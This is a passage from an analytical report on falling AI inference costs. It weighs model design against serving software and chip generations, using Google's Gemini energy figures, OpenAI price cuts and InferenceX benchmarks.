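- machine utilisation: log 1.4 ÷ log 32.2 = 10%

Elsworth and colleagues do not say which changes they counted as "model improvements". If the term covered only model design, design would have contributed nine times as much as engineering on a log scale. They describe the whole 33-fold fall as "driven by software efficiencies" and list the efforts from which they "expect" the gains to have come. The list includes every lever but does not give a factor for any of them over the year.

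| Item on Google's list | Lever |
|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, more efficient attention | Architecture |
| Distillation of large models into Gemini Flash and Flash-Lite | Smaller model trained to match a larger one |
| Narrower number formats | Quantization |
| Speculative decoding, larger batches, compilers | Hardware-aware engineering |
| Moving models between machines as demand changes | Hardware-aware engineering |
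| Google's own AI chips, called TPUs | Chip improvement |

Google's headings also don't separate engineering from model design. Google lists distillation under "Optimized inference and serving" beside speculative decoding, although only distillation replaces the model. The saving from larger batches comes partly from each. Elsworth and colleagues explain that a smaller model can serve more requests at once while still answering quickly enough, so some of that saving depends on the model being smaller.

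Some items on the list explain why Gemini is efficient but not why it became more efficient that year. According to the paper, the Transformer, the basic design of nearly all current language models, brought a 10- to 100-fold gain in efficiency over earlier designs. Gemini models are all Transformers, so this contributed nothing to the fall in energy per prompt after May 2024. The paper gives the same range for mixture of experts, which contributed to the fall only to the extent that the models of May 2025 used it more, or better, than those of a year earlier.

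Multiplying 23 by 1.4 accounts for almost the whole fall, which leaves no room for a sizeable separate hardware factor. Yet Google's chips did improve. The Heart of Tech's *Google's Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two* reports the company's statement that Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, is nearly 30 times as power-efficient as its first Cloud TPU from 2018. That averages about 1.6-fold a year over seven years. Google does not replace all its machines every year, so the gain across the fleet was probably smaller, but it is unlikely to have been zero. The factor of 23 most likely includes that gain.

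Engineering would match everything else combined, overturning the 90% figure, if it supplied a factor of 5.7, which is half of the 32.2-fold fall on a log scale. Utilisation supplies a factor of 1.4, so serving software would need to supply another factor of about 4 from within the factor of 23. That is a lot for one year, but possible for a service that started out inefficient. Model design could also stop being the largest contributor without engineering reaching half. If software, quantization and chips together made up a factor of 6 within the 23, model design would keep a factor of 3.8, or about 39% of the fall.

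A comparison with ChatGPT suggests that Gemini started out inefficient, or at least with a model that used a great deal of energy. A 33-fold fall to 0.24 Wh implies that the median prompt took about 8 Wh in May 2024. Elsworth and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate of about 0.3 Wh for a typical ChatGPT prompt with GPT-4o. Google's figure has a wider scope, but in May 2025 its widest count was only 2.4 times its narrowest, far too little to explain the gap between 8 Wh and 0.3 Wh. Part of the year's progress may therefore have been a one-off correction, whether Google made it by changing the model or by serving it more efficiently.

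The shift between models casts more doubt on the size of the fall than on its cause. If Google moved most users from a large model to a distilled one that answered equally well, the saving was real and counts as model design in the broad sense. The median would still exaggerate the saving, because it ignores the traffic that stayed with the large model. Gomes (2025), in *Our approach to energy innovation and AI's environmental footprint*, writes for Google that the fall came "while delivering higher-quality responses", but Elsworth and colleagues do not compare the quality of answers at the two dates. The 33-fold fall therefore describes a product whose models, users and answers all changed, rather than a fixed model or a fixed level of capability.

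### What critics asked for

Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, praises Google for measuring energy use in a real service, where earlier work had relied on estimates or small test systems. He notes that Google's paper does not precisely define a prompt, name the models, or give per-token figures or percentiles that would show how much energy the heaviest prompts use. He adds that it covers only text prompts in the Gemini app, not images, video or Google's other AI products.

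The missing token counts matter most for dividing credit between engineering and model design, because shorter answers alone would lower the energy per prompt. Google mentions "hybrid reasoning" among its efficient designs, meaning models that can answer with or without writing out intermediate steps. A model that skips those steps on easy questions uses less energy even if the serving software and the size of the network stay the same.

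The paper's median covers only models that serve the Gemini app, so search traffic cannot have lowered it. An anonymous Hacker News commenter called esperent suspected that it covered all of Google's models, including a tiny one that handles every search query. The commenter's more general complaint still holds, because the paper doesn't name the models, so nobody outside Google can tell whether any single model became 33 times more efficient.

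Comparisons with competitors have the same problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh. AI Singapore's *Is Google's Reveal of Gemini's Impact Progress or Greenwashing?* (2025) points out that this is an average, while Google's 0.24 Wh for Gemini is a median. Altman also did not say what his number includes.

Other objections concern the environment. They have little bearing on cost and don't change the measured electricity per prompt. Shaolei Ren, an engineering professor at the University of California, Riverside, told The Verge that Google was "just hiding the critical information". The Decoder objects that a comparison with nine seconds of television distracts from the billions of prompts people send each day. Mytton notes that Google counts only the water its data centres use on site, not the water used to generate their electricity.

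### From electricity to dollars

Electricity is a small part of the cost of inference. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If the host, idle machines and overhead add 72% to that, as they do in Google's fleet, the total is about 1.2 kilowatts. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 12 cents an hour, compared with the $2 rent in the worked example above. Most of the rest of the rent pays for the machine. A change that saves power without freeing up machines would barely lower the cost of a prompt.

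The paper's carbon figures include a better proxy for dollars. Google spreads the emissions from manufacturing its machines over the hours they are in use. These emissions, combined with a category of direct emissions, fell 36-fold per median prompt, which Elsworth and colleagues attribute to fewer machine-hours per prompt. Companies spread the purchase price of machines in much the same way, so the cost of the median prompt probably fell by a similar factor, or by less if newer machines cost more per hour. But this figure also has the problems of using a median.

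On the *Q4 earnings call* in February 2026, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, said that the company had lowered the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78% over 2025, a factor of about 4.5. He attributed the saving to "model optimizations, efficiency and utilization improvements", but did not say how much each contributed or whether a unit is a token, a prompt or something else.

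The average cost of serving Gemini fell by a factor of 4.5 during 2025, far less than the factor of 33 by which the energy of its median prompt fell between May 2024 and May 2025. The two periods overlap from January to mid-May 2025. At a steady pace, the median prompt's energy would have fallen by a factor of about 3.7 in those months, and a matching fall in cost would leave little of the 4.5 for the rest of the year. So either most of the fall in energy came in 2024, or the average cost fell much more slowly than the median prompt's energy. The second would be unsurprising if the unit cost is an average over all traffic, because long, expensive requests raise an average but have little effect on a median.

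Pichai (2024) credited a different set of causes for the savings on AI Overviews, the summaries that Gemini writes above Google Search results. On the earnings call for the third quarter of 2024, he said that Google had cut the machine cost of these queries by more than 90% in eighteen months "through hardware, engineering, and technical breakthroughs", while doubling the size of the custom Gemini model behind them. The cost therefore fell at least 4.6-fold a year, about as fast as Gemini's unit cost in 2025. A smaller model cannot explain the drop, but a change in architecture might, because a mixture-of-experts model can double in total size and still use fewer parameters for each token.

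Alphabet has come closest to a fixed-model comparison in a statement from April 2026, which said Google had cut the cost of core AI responses by more than 30% since upgrading AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational form of search, to Gemini 3. Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, attributed this to "continued hardware and engineering breakthroughs". Google had upgraded AI Overviews only about three months earlier. Gemini 3 is a family of models, though, and Google may have moved some queries to a cheaper one. Google's new inference chip, TPU 8i, offers 80% better performance per dollar than its predecessor, but Google introduced it only the week before the call, too late to explain much of the saving.

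Three months later, in the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said that AI Mode responses cost less than at any time since the product's launch, thanks to "engineering and hardware optimizations". He gave no percentage for the drop and again did not separate engineering from hardware.

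## Serving software: the same model made cheaper on the same chips

Measuring the effect of engineering separately from that of hardware requires keeping the same model and chip and changing only the software that runs the model. Such software saves money by removing waste. Serving software in 2021 and 2022 was wasteful because its designers had mostly worked with models that answer in a single pass rather than one token at a time.

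### FlashAttention and slow memory

A GPU has two kinds of memory. The large one, 80 GB on an H100, holds the weights and the KV cache, and the cost formula uses its bandwidth. The small one is next to the arithmetic units and is many times faster, but it holds only tens of megabytes.

Attention compares each token with every token before it. A straightforward program first computes a table of relevance scores for every pair of tokens and writes it to the large memory. It then reads the table back, turns the scores into fractions that add up to one, and writes those out too. Finally, it reads the fractions and uses them to average the values. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, each head's table has 67 million entries and takes up 134 MB. In the 70-billion-parameter model of the worked example, with 64 heads in each of 80 layers, the tables total 687 GB, and the program moves that amount four times.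 Eight H100s need about 0.1 seconds for this traffic, compared with about 0.14 seconds at full speed for all the multiplications of the prompt with the weights.

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2022, never writes the tables out. It loads a block of keys and values into the small memory, computes the scores for that block, adds the weighted values to a running result and discards the scores. The fractions depend on the sum over all the scores, which isn't complete until the last block, so the program keeps a running sum and rescales the result with each block. Apart from rounding, the answer is the same as when the tables are written out.

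Dao and colleagues made attention up to 7.6 times as fast in GPT-2, a small early language model, and trained the whole model up to three times as fast as the widely used Hugging Face code did. They trained another model, BERT, 15% faster than a record-setting run that experts had already tuned. Later versions adapted their method to newer chips. On Nvidia's H100, version 2 reached only 35% of the chip's peak arithmetic speed, while version 3 reached 75% in 2024. Version 4, published in 2026 for Nvidia's B200, reached 71% of that chip's peak and ran up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's own library. At 71% to 75% of peak, even a perfect program could make attention in prefill only about 1.3 or 1.4 times as fast.

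FlashAttention matters less in decode. Only one new token is compared with the others, so the table has a single row, and nearly all the time is spent reading the KV cache. FlashAttention has to read the cache too, so it cannot lower the $3.56 per million tokens that each request's own cache costs in the worked example.

### Fuller batches

Early servers used static batching, which means they processed a group of requests together and accepted new ones only when the whole group had finished. Suppose four requests need answers of 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens. The server runs for 1,000 steps and could produce four tokens at each step, or 4,000 in total, but it produces only 1,600. For the last 700 steps, it reads all the model's weights at each step to serve one user.

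With continuous batching, the server decides again at every step which requests to process together. When a request finishes, the server gives its place to the next one in the queue. Gyeong-In Yu and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 in a system called Orca. On a model the size of GPT-3, Orca handled up to 36.9 times as many requests as Nvidia's FasterTransformer at the same delay.

That number depends as much on the baseline as on the method. In 2023 the software company Anyscale compared several serving programs running a 13-billion-parameter model on one A100 chip. Continuous batching produced eight times as many tokens as simple static batching. FasterTransformer, which also used static batches but had better-written code, produced four times as many, so the gain from continuous batching over FasterTransformer was only twofold.

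A server can fill its places only if the caches fit in memory. Because the length of an answer can't be known in advance, early software reserved one continuous stretch of memory for the longest possible answer. Woosuk Kwon and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, found in 2023 that existing systems used only 20% to 38% of their cache memory for actual tokens. Their remedy, PagedAttention, is based on how operating systems manage memory. It divides the cache into blocks of, for example, 16 tokens, puts each block wherever there is room, and keeps a list of which blocks belong to which request. The server adds a block only when the last one is full, so a request wastes at most 15 tokens' worth of memory. In the worked example that is 39 MB, while a full reservation for 8,192 tokens takes 21.5 GB.

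Kwon and colleagues built vLLM around this idea, and it served two to four times as many requests as FasterTransformer and Orca at the same delay. Gschwind names vLLM and SGLang as popular open-source serving frameworks. Continuous batching and paged memory are now standard, and a company that adopts vLLM gets both at once, so any further savings must come from other changes.

### Reusing earlier work

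Many prompts begin with the same text. A company's chatbot places the same instructions before every question, and an agent, a model working through a task in many steps, sends its whole history back to the server at each step. With prefix caching, the server keeps the KV cache of earlier requests for a while, and when a new prompt starts with the same tokens, it processes only what follows. The match has to be exact from the first token on, because the keys and values of each token depend on everything before it.

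Prefix caching saves agents a lot of processing. A task might start with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code and need 30 requests, each adding 1,000 tokens to the history. The server would process 735,000 input tokens without prefix caching and 39,000 with it, about a nineteenth as many. According to 字母榜's *推理成本砍掉一半以上，OpenAI摸着DeepSeek过河* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, OpenAI promises developers in its documentation that prompt caching will reduce delay by up to 80% and input costs by up to 90%. The 90% is a discount to customers, and OpenAI's own saving may be larger or smaller.

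Reused tokens still add to the cost because they occupy memory between requests and decode has to read them for every new token. *The Next 1000x Cost Saving of LLM*, a blog post from November 2025, points out that an agent's total cache reads grow with the square of the number of steps and already make up more than half the cost of coding tools such as Cursor.

How often the server finds a match depends partly on programs that don't run on the GPU. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how the company's agent software only adds to the end of the history and always lists its tools in the same order, because changing one word near the beginning would make all the cached work after it useless. The server that holds the right cache may also be busy. In Latent Space's *The Inference Engineering Masterclass*, Philip Kiely of the hosting company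 Baseten says its router looks both for free capacity and for a machine that has already processed part of the prompt.

### Guessing ahead

Speculative decoding, in which a large model checks the proposals of a small draft model, spreads one reading of the weights and the cache over several tokens. The large model processes the proposals as it would process a prompt, and calculates at each position what it would have written itself. The server keeps the proposals up to the first one that fails the check, and adds one token from the large model. If each proposal passes with probability *a*, and the draft model proposes *k* tokens, the average yield is

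tokens per pass = (1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) ÷ (1 − *a*)

When the draft model proposes three tokens, one pass of the large model yields 2.95 tokens on average at an acceptance rate of 80%, and 1.88 at 50%. At the 80% rate, the worked example's cost would fall from $4.57 to $1.55 if the draft model cost nothing to run.

Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues at Google published the method in 2022 and used it to make a translation and summarisation model two to three times as fast. They served one request at a time, which is the most favourable case. Much of the work since then has aimed to raise the acceptance rate. Ali Taha of Baseten told Latent Space that his team trains draft models on the kind of traffic each customer has, so a model drafting for programmers has seen mostly code. This is harder on a shared service, because the host doesn't know what the next user will ask.

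OpenAI recently reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the design of its own draft model, and that the resulting improvements made token generation more than 15% more efficient in a production service that already used speculative decoding. If the draft model proposes three tokens at a time, raising the acceptance rate from 80% to 89% would have about that effect, although a draft model that needs less compute could also have contributed.

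### Separate servers for reading and writing

Prefill and decode interfere with each other when they share a machine. In the worked example, processing a new prompt of 8,192 tokens occupies the eight chips for at least 0.14 seconds, long enough to generate six more tokens for each of the 23 users already receiving answers. An operator who has promised a certain speed has to run machines below full capacity to absorb such interruptions.

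The solution is to run prefill on one group of chips and decode on another. The prefill group processes the prompt, produces the first token and sends the KV cache across the network to the decode group, which generates the rest. Each group can then use the batch size that suits it, and the operator can buy different hardware for each. The drawback is that the transfer needs a fast network, because the KV cache for a single request in the example is 21.5 GB.

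Two results from before 2025 differ mainly in what was measured. DistServe, a system from Peking University and the University of California, San Diego, handled up to 7.4 times as many requests as earlier software while keeping more than 90% of them within strict delay limits. Splitwise, from Microsoft and the University of Washington, delivered 1.4 times the throughput at 20% lower cost, or 1.75 times the throughput per dollar. A service with looser delay limits has less to gain, so the Splitwise figure is probably the better guide to cost.

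Moving caches around also creates new faults. Taha described a model that worked well on one cluster of machines but repeated the same token endlessly on another, even though the weights were identical. The second cluster had a slower network, which exposed a timing error in the software. Hosts therefore have to verify that a model still behaves the same when they serve it, and the developer of the Kimi models publishes a test that shows how faithfully other companies serve them.

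### Why the gains do not multiply

Multiplying the published factors together gives a cost reduction of hundreds of times, which no service has obtained from software. Much of the overlap arises because these techniques remove the same waste. To see this in the worked example, suppose that conversations are shorter, with requests averaging 2,048 tokens of context, that old software reserves room for 8,192, and that static batching keeps 40% of the places busy, as with the four requests above. Reading the cache then costs $0.89 per million tokens, and reading the weights costs $23.22 divided by the average number of requests in progress.

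| Software | Places | Busy on average | Cost per million tokens | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither technique | 23 | 9.2 | $3.41 | |
| Continuous batching only | 23 | 23 | $1.90 | 1.8× |
| Paged memory only | 93 | 37.2 | $1.51 | 2.3× |
| Both | 93 | 93 | $1.14 | 3.0× |

The two savings would multiply to a factor of 4.1 if they were independent, but together they reach 3.0. Both spread the cost of the weights over more requests, so once one is in place, the other has little of that cost left to reduce. Even an infinite batch would leave the $0.89 cost of the cache.

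Idle arithmetic capacity is another waste that several techniques exploit. Speculative decoding can check four positions in hardly more time than computing one, because the chip's arithmetic units are otherwise waiting for data. Large batches fill the same idle time with other users' requests. At the critical batch size, about 300 on an H100 if the caches are small, no idle time is left. Checking four positions per request would then make the step four times as long but produce only 2.95 times as many tokens, so each token would cost 36% more. Chunked prefill also uses the idle time, by cutting new prompts into pieces and processing a piece alongside each decode step. Chunked prefill and separate servers both reduce interruptions, so an operator who adopts one gains less from the other.

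Speeding up one operation also can't save more time than that operation takes. If attention takes 30% of the time in a step and a new kernel (the program that runs an operation on the GPU) makes it three times as fast, the whole step becomes only 1.25 times as fast. This is one reason a 7.6-fold speedup in attention produced only a threefold speedup in Dao's training runs.

### How much room is left

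Engineers use utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that goes into the model's own calculations, to measure how much serving software can still improve. *The Next 1000x Cost Saving of LLM* puts the utilisation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's serving system at about 35% in prefill and 15% in decode, and rates the system as more efficient than those of many American providers. Taken literally, these figures mean that perfect software could still cut the cost of prefill by a factor of 2.9 and of decode by a factor of 6.7 on the same chips.

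Prefill is limited by arithmetic, so for prefill that is a fair upper bound, though no one will reach it. For decode it's misleading, because the full batch in the worked example uses only 2% of the chips' arithmetic capacity while reading memory at maximum speed throughout. Better kernels wouldn't help there, but a method that produces more tokens from each read of memory, such as speculative decoding, would. If real servers reach 75% of nominal bandwidth, as Erdil assumes, perfect kernels would make decode a third faster.

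DeepSeek reaches 15% partly because its models have a small KV cache and because it spreads their experts over many chips (expert parallelism). The limit on what serving software can achieve therefore depends on the model's design, and a new architecture can raise it.

Kiely is more optimistic. He told Latent Space that engineers in a mature field such as finance celebrate improvements of a twentieth of a percent, while his own field still publishes gains of 20%, 100% or 200%. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* mentions a method, released by DeepSeek in the summer of 2026, that can speed up requests by 60% to 85%. Gains this large are evidence that software still has waste to remove. However, Kiely's employer, Baseten, sells faster inference, and many of the published numbers are speeds for a single user. When a new open model comes out, hosts beat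 each other's speeds within days, and the podcast gives an example of 90 tokens a second one day and 150 the next. A host can also reach such speeds by using smaller batches, which makes every token more expensive. Repeated benchmarks of the open model gpt-oss-120b on the same chips test cost more directly, and they belong with the comparison of chip generations.

Software gains are also hard to separate from hardware gains. The blog post forecasts the sources of savings over the next three years but does not list serving software separately. It includes software in the figures for new chips and larger systems "to avoid double counting", because a new chip reaches its potential only after engineers have rewritten the software for it. For example, software changes more than doubled FlashAttention's speed on the H100, from 35% to 75% of the chip's peak, but buyers had already paid for that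 speed when they bought the chip.

### OpenAI's o3 price cut

OpenAI is the best-known company to have credited large price cuts to serving software. On 10 June 2025 it lowered the price of o3 by 80%, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. It said it had optimised the software that served o3 and that the model was exactly the same. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, retested o3 and found no difference in performance.

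So there is good evidence that the model did not change, and the price is public, but OpenAI published no figure for what o3 cost to run. An 80% price cut could come from a fivefold fall in cost, in markup, or a mix of the two. The timing makes a fivefold fall in cost less likely. OpenAI had released o3 only eight weeks earlier, and if software alone made it five times cheaper to run in that time, the company had launched it on very inefficient servers. The new price was also the same as that of GPT-4.1, a model without extended reasoning that OpenAI had introduced in April. If the two models are similar in size, which OpenAI has never disclosed, o3's first price probably included a premium for being the best model available, and competition removed it.

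### The reported halving of June 2026

According to The Information's *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half*, OpenAI engineers told colleagues in June 2026 that newly discovered optimisations could more than halve the cost of running existing models. When they applied these to ChatGPT for visitors without an account, this version at one point needed only a couple of hundred Nvidia GPUs.

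All of this rests on one unnamed person who knew of the discussions. The number of GPUs is hard to interpret because OpenAI limits how much such visitors can use ChatGPT, and nobody has said how many GPUs served them before. The Decoder adds that the saving may not carry over to the full product. The reporter behind the story says OpenAI keeps the method from most of its own staff for fear that other laboratories would copy it, according to 龙's article *OpenAI压缩推理成本50%，对外发动价格战、对内严守机密* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

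Accounts disagree about the method. The Information did not identify it, but listed quantization, KV caching, batching and the routing of easy queries to cheaper models as possibilities. Only caching and batching are plainly serving software. Quantization changes the model's numbers and routing replaces the model for some users, so any savings from those two would count as model design in the broad sense.

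字母榜 instead attributes the saving mainly to the KV cache and says that hundreds of GPUs now do what tens of thousands did before. It also cites the technology commentator Andrew Curran as saying that a team that had split off from OpenAI had made a breakthrough in architecture, especially in memory efficiency, and would soon publish its results. If that breakthrough explained the halving, the saving would be due to model design.

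The first account, which credits systems work, is more credible, though OpenAI has not confirmed it. The Information described optimisations to existing models, whereas a new architecture normally requires a new or retrained model. It also gave no earlier GPU count that would support a fall from tens of thousands. And OpenAI hides its method from its own employees, which does not fit with a team outside the company being about to publish it. Curran may have been writing about something else.

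### GPT-5.6 Luna, July 2026

OpenAI's engineering post of 29 July 2026 is the firmest evidence on the company's costs because it gives two official figures. New kernels, many of which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote, lowered the total cost of serving by 20%, a factor of 1.25. The better draft model added the factor of 1.15. If the two gains are independent and token generation makes up nearly all of the cost, they multiply to 1.44. OpenAI also says that better load balancing, the distribution of requests over machines, "dramatically reduced" costs, but gives no figure. The post does not mention the halving reported in June, which may come from the same work, overlap with it or be separate.

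The next day, OpenAI announced in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) that it was passing these gains on to customers. It cut the price of Luna, the smallest model in the family, by 80% and the price of Terra, the middle model, by 20%. The price of Sol, the largest, stayed the same.

The documented savings explain only part of Luna's price cut. They account for a factor of 1.44 out of 5, or 23% on a log scale. The remaining factor of 3.5 has to come from load balancing, work that OpenAI has not described, a change to Luna itself, or OpenAI's margin. OpenAI did not say that Luna was unchanged, as it had said of o3. In its announcement, it credited improvements in how it builds its models as well as in how it serves them.

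The three price changes are also hard to explain by a common saving. Load balancing and kernels should help all three models, if not equally. Yet Luna went from a fifth of Sol's price to a twenty-fifth overnight. Unless Luna's running costs had also fallen fivefold relative to Sol's, at least one of the prices had little to do with cost. Terra's 20% price cut happens to match the kernel saving exactly. Sol's price did not fall, although OpenAI's two figures come from work on Sol, so the company appears to have kept the saving on that model.

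Competition gave OpenAI a reason to accept a lower margin on its cheapest model. Moyo (2026), in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war*, describes the cuts as part of a contest between vendors over cost and speed. The size of the margin before the cuts is uncertain. 字母榜 puts the gross margin of OpenAI's business with developers at 39% in the first quarter of 2026, without naming a source. If that figure is right and applied to Luna, the model cost 61 cents to run for every dollar of revenue, and giving up the whole margin would have allowed a price cut by a factor of 1.6. Combined with the documented factor of 1.44, that makes 2.4, which leaves a factor of about 2 unexplained. A separate halving of costs in June would account for the rest almost exactly. But it could also be explained if Luna's margin was far above the average, or if OpenAI now sells the model at a loss.

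Prices fell again within two months. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that GPT-6 Luna went on sale in September 2026 at $0.10 per million input tokens, half the price of its predecessor and a tenth of what that predecessor had cost in July. OpenAI again credited inference and caching. But this time the model was new and scored higher on benchmarks, so we can't tell from the price how much of the drop came from better serving rather than better design.

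## Chip generations: two open models benchmarked on successive hardware

Outsiders cannot run OpenAI's closed models, so they cannot separate the effects of software, chips and new models on its prices. Open-weight models allow a cleaner test. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, has run such models on successive chips since October 2025 for its benchmark InferenceX, originally called InferenceMAX. It repeats the runs as serving software improves. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *InferenceMAX™*, explain that hardware progresses in yearly jumps, while software improves every day.

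Two of the first models in the benchmark were gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Both are mixture-of-experts models. The OpenAI model has about 117 billion parameters and fits on a single chip. DeepSeek-R1 has about 670 billion and needs many chips, so its cost also depends on the network that connects them.

### What InferenceX measures

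InferenceX's standard test sends a server requests with about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and varies how many the server handles at once. It records the speed per user, in tokens per second, and the throughput per chip, which counts all users' tokens together. Handling more requests at once raises throughput but lowers speed, so each chip's result is a curve.

The table shows part of the curve for gpt-oss-120b on Nvidia's B200, a chip from the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's Hopper generation. The throughput figures come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU rankings* and its comparison of the B200 with AMD's MI355X. The costs are based on the hourly cost of $1.73 per B200 in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*.

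| Speed per user (tokens/s) | Throughput per chip (tokens/s) | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44,489 | 1.1 cents |
| 104 | 32,860 | 1.5 cents |
| 171 | 20,448 | 2.4 cents |
| 238 | 13,725 | 3.5 cents |

Getting answers almost five times as fast costs about three times as much per token. The trade-off can be much steeper for large models. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a case in which raising the speed from 25 to 260 tokens a second cut throughput per chip from 5,900 to 200, about 30-fold.

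These costs are far below the dollar figures in the worked example, partly because InferenceX also counts input tokens, which make up eight of every nine tokens. Assigning the whole cost to output tokens would raise 1.5 cents to 13. The costs are also low because the $1.73 is an estimate of what a very large cloud company pays to own and run a B200, which is well below what a renter pays. However, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) point out in *InferenceX v2* that the benchmark uses random text and switches off prefix caching, so a service with repetitive prompts could have lower costs.

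### Better software on the same chip

In October 2025 Nvidia reported that software alone had cut the cost of running gpt-oss-120b on Blackwell from $0.11 to $0.02 per million tokens within two months, a factor of about 5.5. Much of this saving probably made up for a slow start, since both the model and the chip were new. Programmers had to rewrite Hopper's kernels because they do not run on Blackwell (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*).

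The cost has fallen more slowly since then. In SemiAnalysis' more recent results, it is 1.5 cents at 104 tokens a second. Even allowing for rounding in Nvidia's 2 cents, that is a further reduction by a factor of at most 1.7, assuming Nvidia used a similar speed and hourly cost.

The pattern was similar for DeepSeek-R1. Patel and colleagues report that its throughput on the B200 with the serving framework SGLang doubled at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026. On AMD's MI355X, throughput nearly doubled in less than two months. On a server of H200s, which are Hopper chips with more memory, throughput did not change in four months because the software was already close to the hardware's limit for this workload.

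Turning on speculative decoding for DeepSeek-R1 reduced its cost more than months of kernel work did. The model has extra output layers that propose several tokens ahead, so the server does not need a separate draft model. In one Blackwell configuration, this lowered the cost from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens, a factor of 4.4, with no significant loss of accuracy. As with other forms of speculative decoding, the saving shrinks at large batch sizes.

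### From Hopper to Blackwell

Nvidia claims much larger gains from its chips than from its software. According to IT-Online, the company says that its GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, processes up to 50 times as many tokens per megawatt as Hopper, at up to 35 times lower cost per token. According to Converge Digest, the 35-fold saving is for agents that need quick responses. For prompts of 128,000 tokens, the rack's cost per token is at most 1.5 times lower than that of the earlier GB200 rack.

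In SemiAnalysis' own benchmarks of DeepSeek-R1, Patel and colleagues found that Blackwell racks produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as Hopper at 40 tokens a second per user, and 65 times as many at 116. At 75 tokens a second, a chip in a GB200 rack produced up to 55 times as many tokens as an H100, and it costs about 1.6 times as much per hour, so it produced roughly 35 times as many tokens per dollar.

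The ratio of Blackwell's throughput to the H100's grows at higher speeds because each chip has a maximum. As a chip nears its maximum speed, the server can process only a few requests at a time and throughput falls sharply. The H100 reaches its maximum at a lower speed, so the ratio at 116 tokens a second reflects the H100's drop in throughput as much as Blackwell's improvement.

The lower figure is the relevant one for most paying customers. Patel and colleagues found that a typical company offering DeepSeek-R1 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, delivered about 35 tokens a second. At that speed, Blackwell's advantage should be close to tenfold.

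Even this tenfold gain is only partly due to a better chip. A B200 reads its memory 2.4 times as fast as an H100 but costs about 1.5 times as much per hour ($1.73 versus $1.17), so memory bandwidth per dollar rose by a factor of 1.6. The Blackwell runs also used four-bit numbers, which Hopper chips cannot calculate with directly, while the Hopper runs used eight-bit ones. Patel and colleagues report that the GB300's greatest advantage per chip was 100-fold with four-bit numbers and 65-fold with eight-bit numbers, which suggests the format contributes a factor of about 1.5. Together, bandwidth per dollar and number format explain a factor of 2.4 and leave a factor of about 4 unexplained.

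Memory size and the network probably account for most of the rest. At eight bits, DeepSeek-R1's weights take up about 670 GB, more than the 640 GB of memory in a server of eight H100s, so a host has to spread the model over several servers. Each chip can send only 50 to 100 GB a second between servers, compared with 900 GB a second between Blackwell chips in the same rack. A fast network lets dozens of chips share one copy of the weights. With 32 chips, each reads only about 21 billion parameters per step, and the host doesn't waste memory bandwidth on reading duplicates.

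The GB200 rack and ordinary servers of eight B200s use nearly the same chip, so comparing them shows the effect of the rack. On DeepSeek-R1 at 60 tokens a second per user, each chip in the rack produced almost three times as many tokens as one in a server. At 130 tokens a second the advantage had gone, and the rack cost more per token. In a later comparison of Blackwell Ultra chips, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost per million tokens at $0.14 in the rack and $0.37 in the server at 167 tokens a second, but at $0.67 and $0.65 at 240. At the higher speeds few requests are in progress, so there is little data to send and a fast network doesn't help.

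The smaller gpt-oss-120b gains less from a rack. At a speed of 127 tokens a second, SemiAnalysis measured a throughput of 39,042 tokens a second per GB200 chip, about 1.4 times what the B200's curve implies at that speed. The pages that compare chips on this model pair the B200 with AMD's chips, not with Hopper. At 83 tokens a second, SemiAnalysis found that the B200 had 6.9 times the throughput of the MI300X, AMD's chip from the H100's generation, at a cost 3.8 times lower. This comparison is between manufacturers as well as generations, but it suggests that the enormous ratios are specific to large models at high speeds.

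Results for newer models depend heavily on whether anyone has written kernels for the chip being tested. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replayed recorded coding-agent sessions with long histories and many repeated prompts. For Qwen3.5, B300s running at four-bit precision were 12 times better per dollar than H100s, close to the lower figure for DeepSeek-R1. For MiniMax M3, ordinary Blackwell servers beat the more expensive racks because nobody had tuned kernels to use the racks' larger network. Hopper did badly on Kimi K3, which SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes to missing kernels rather than to the hardware. It concludes that differences between chip generations partly reflect how much attention engineers have given each one.

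### Rubin and the year-old baseline

The next generation, Nvidia's Vera Rubin, shows how old software can inflate a hardware ratio. In July 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave announced that a Rubin rack running DeepSeek-R1 had produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack at the same speed per user. Ibarra and colleagues noticed that the GB200 results dated from 2025, so they redid the comparison with their own GB200 results from July 2026 and converted it to cost. The last column of the table divides one ratio by the other to estimate roughly how much a year of software work had saved on the GB200.

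| Speed per user (tokens/s) | Rubin's cost advantage over GB200 with 2025 software | Over GB200 with July 2026 software | Implied software gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | A little over 2× | About 1.5× | About 1.4× |
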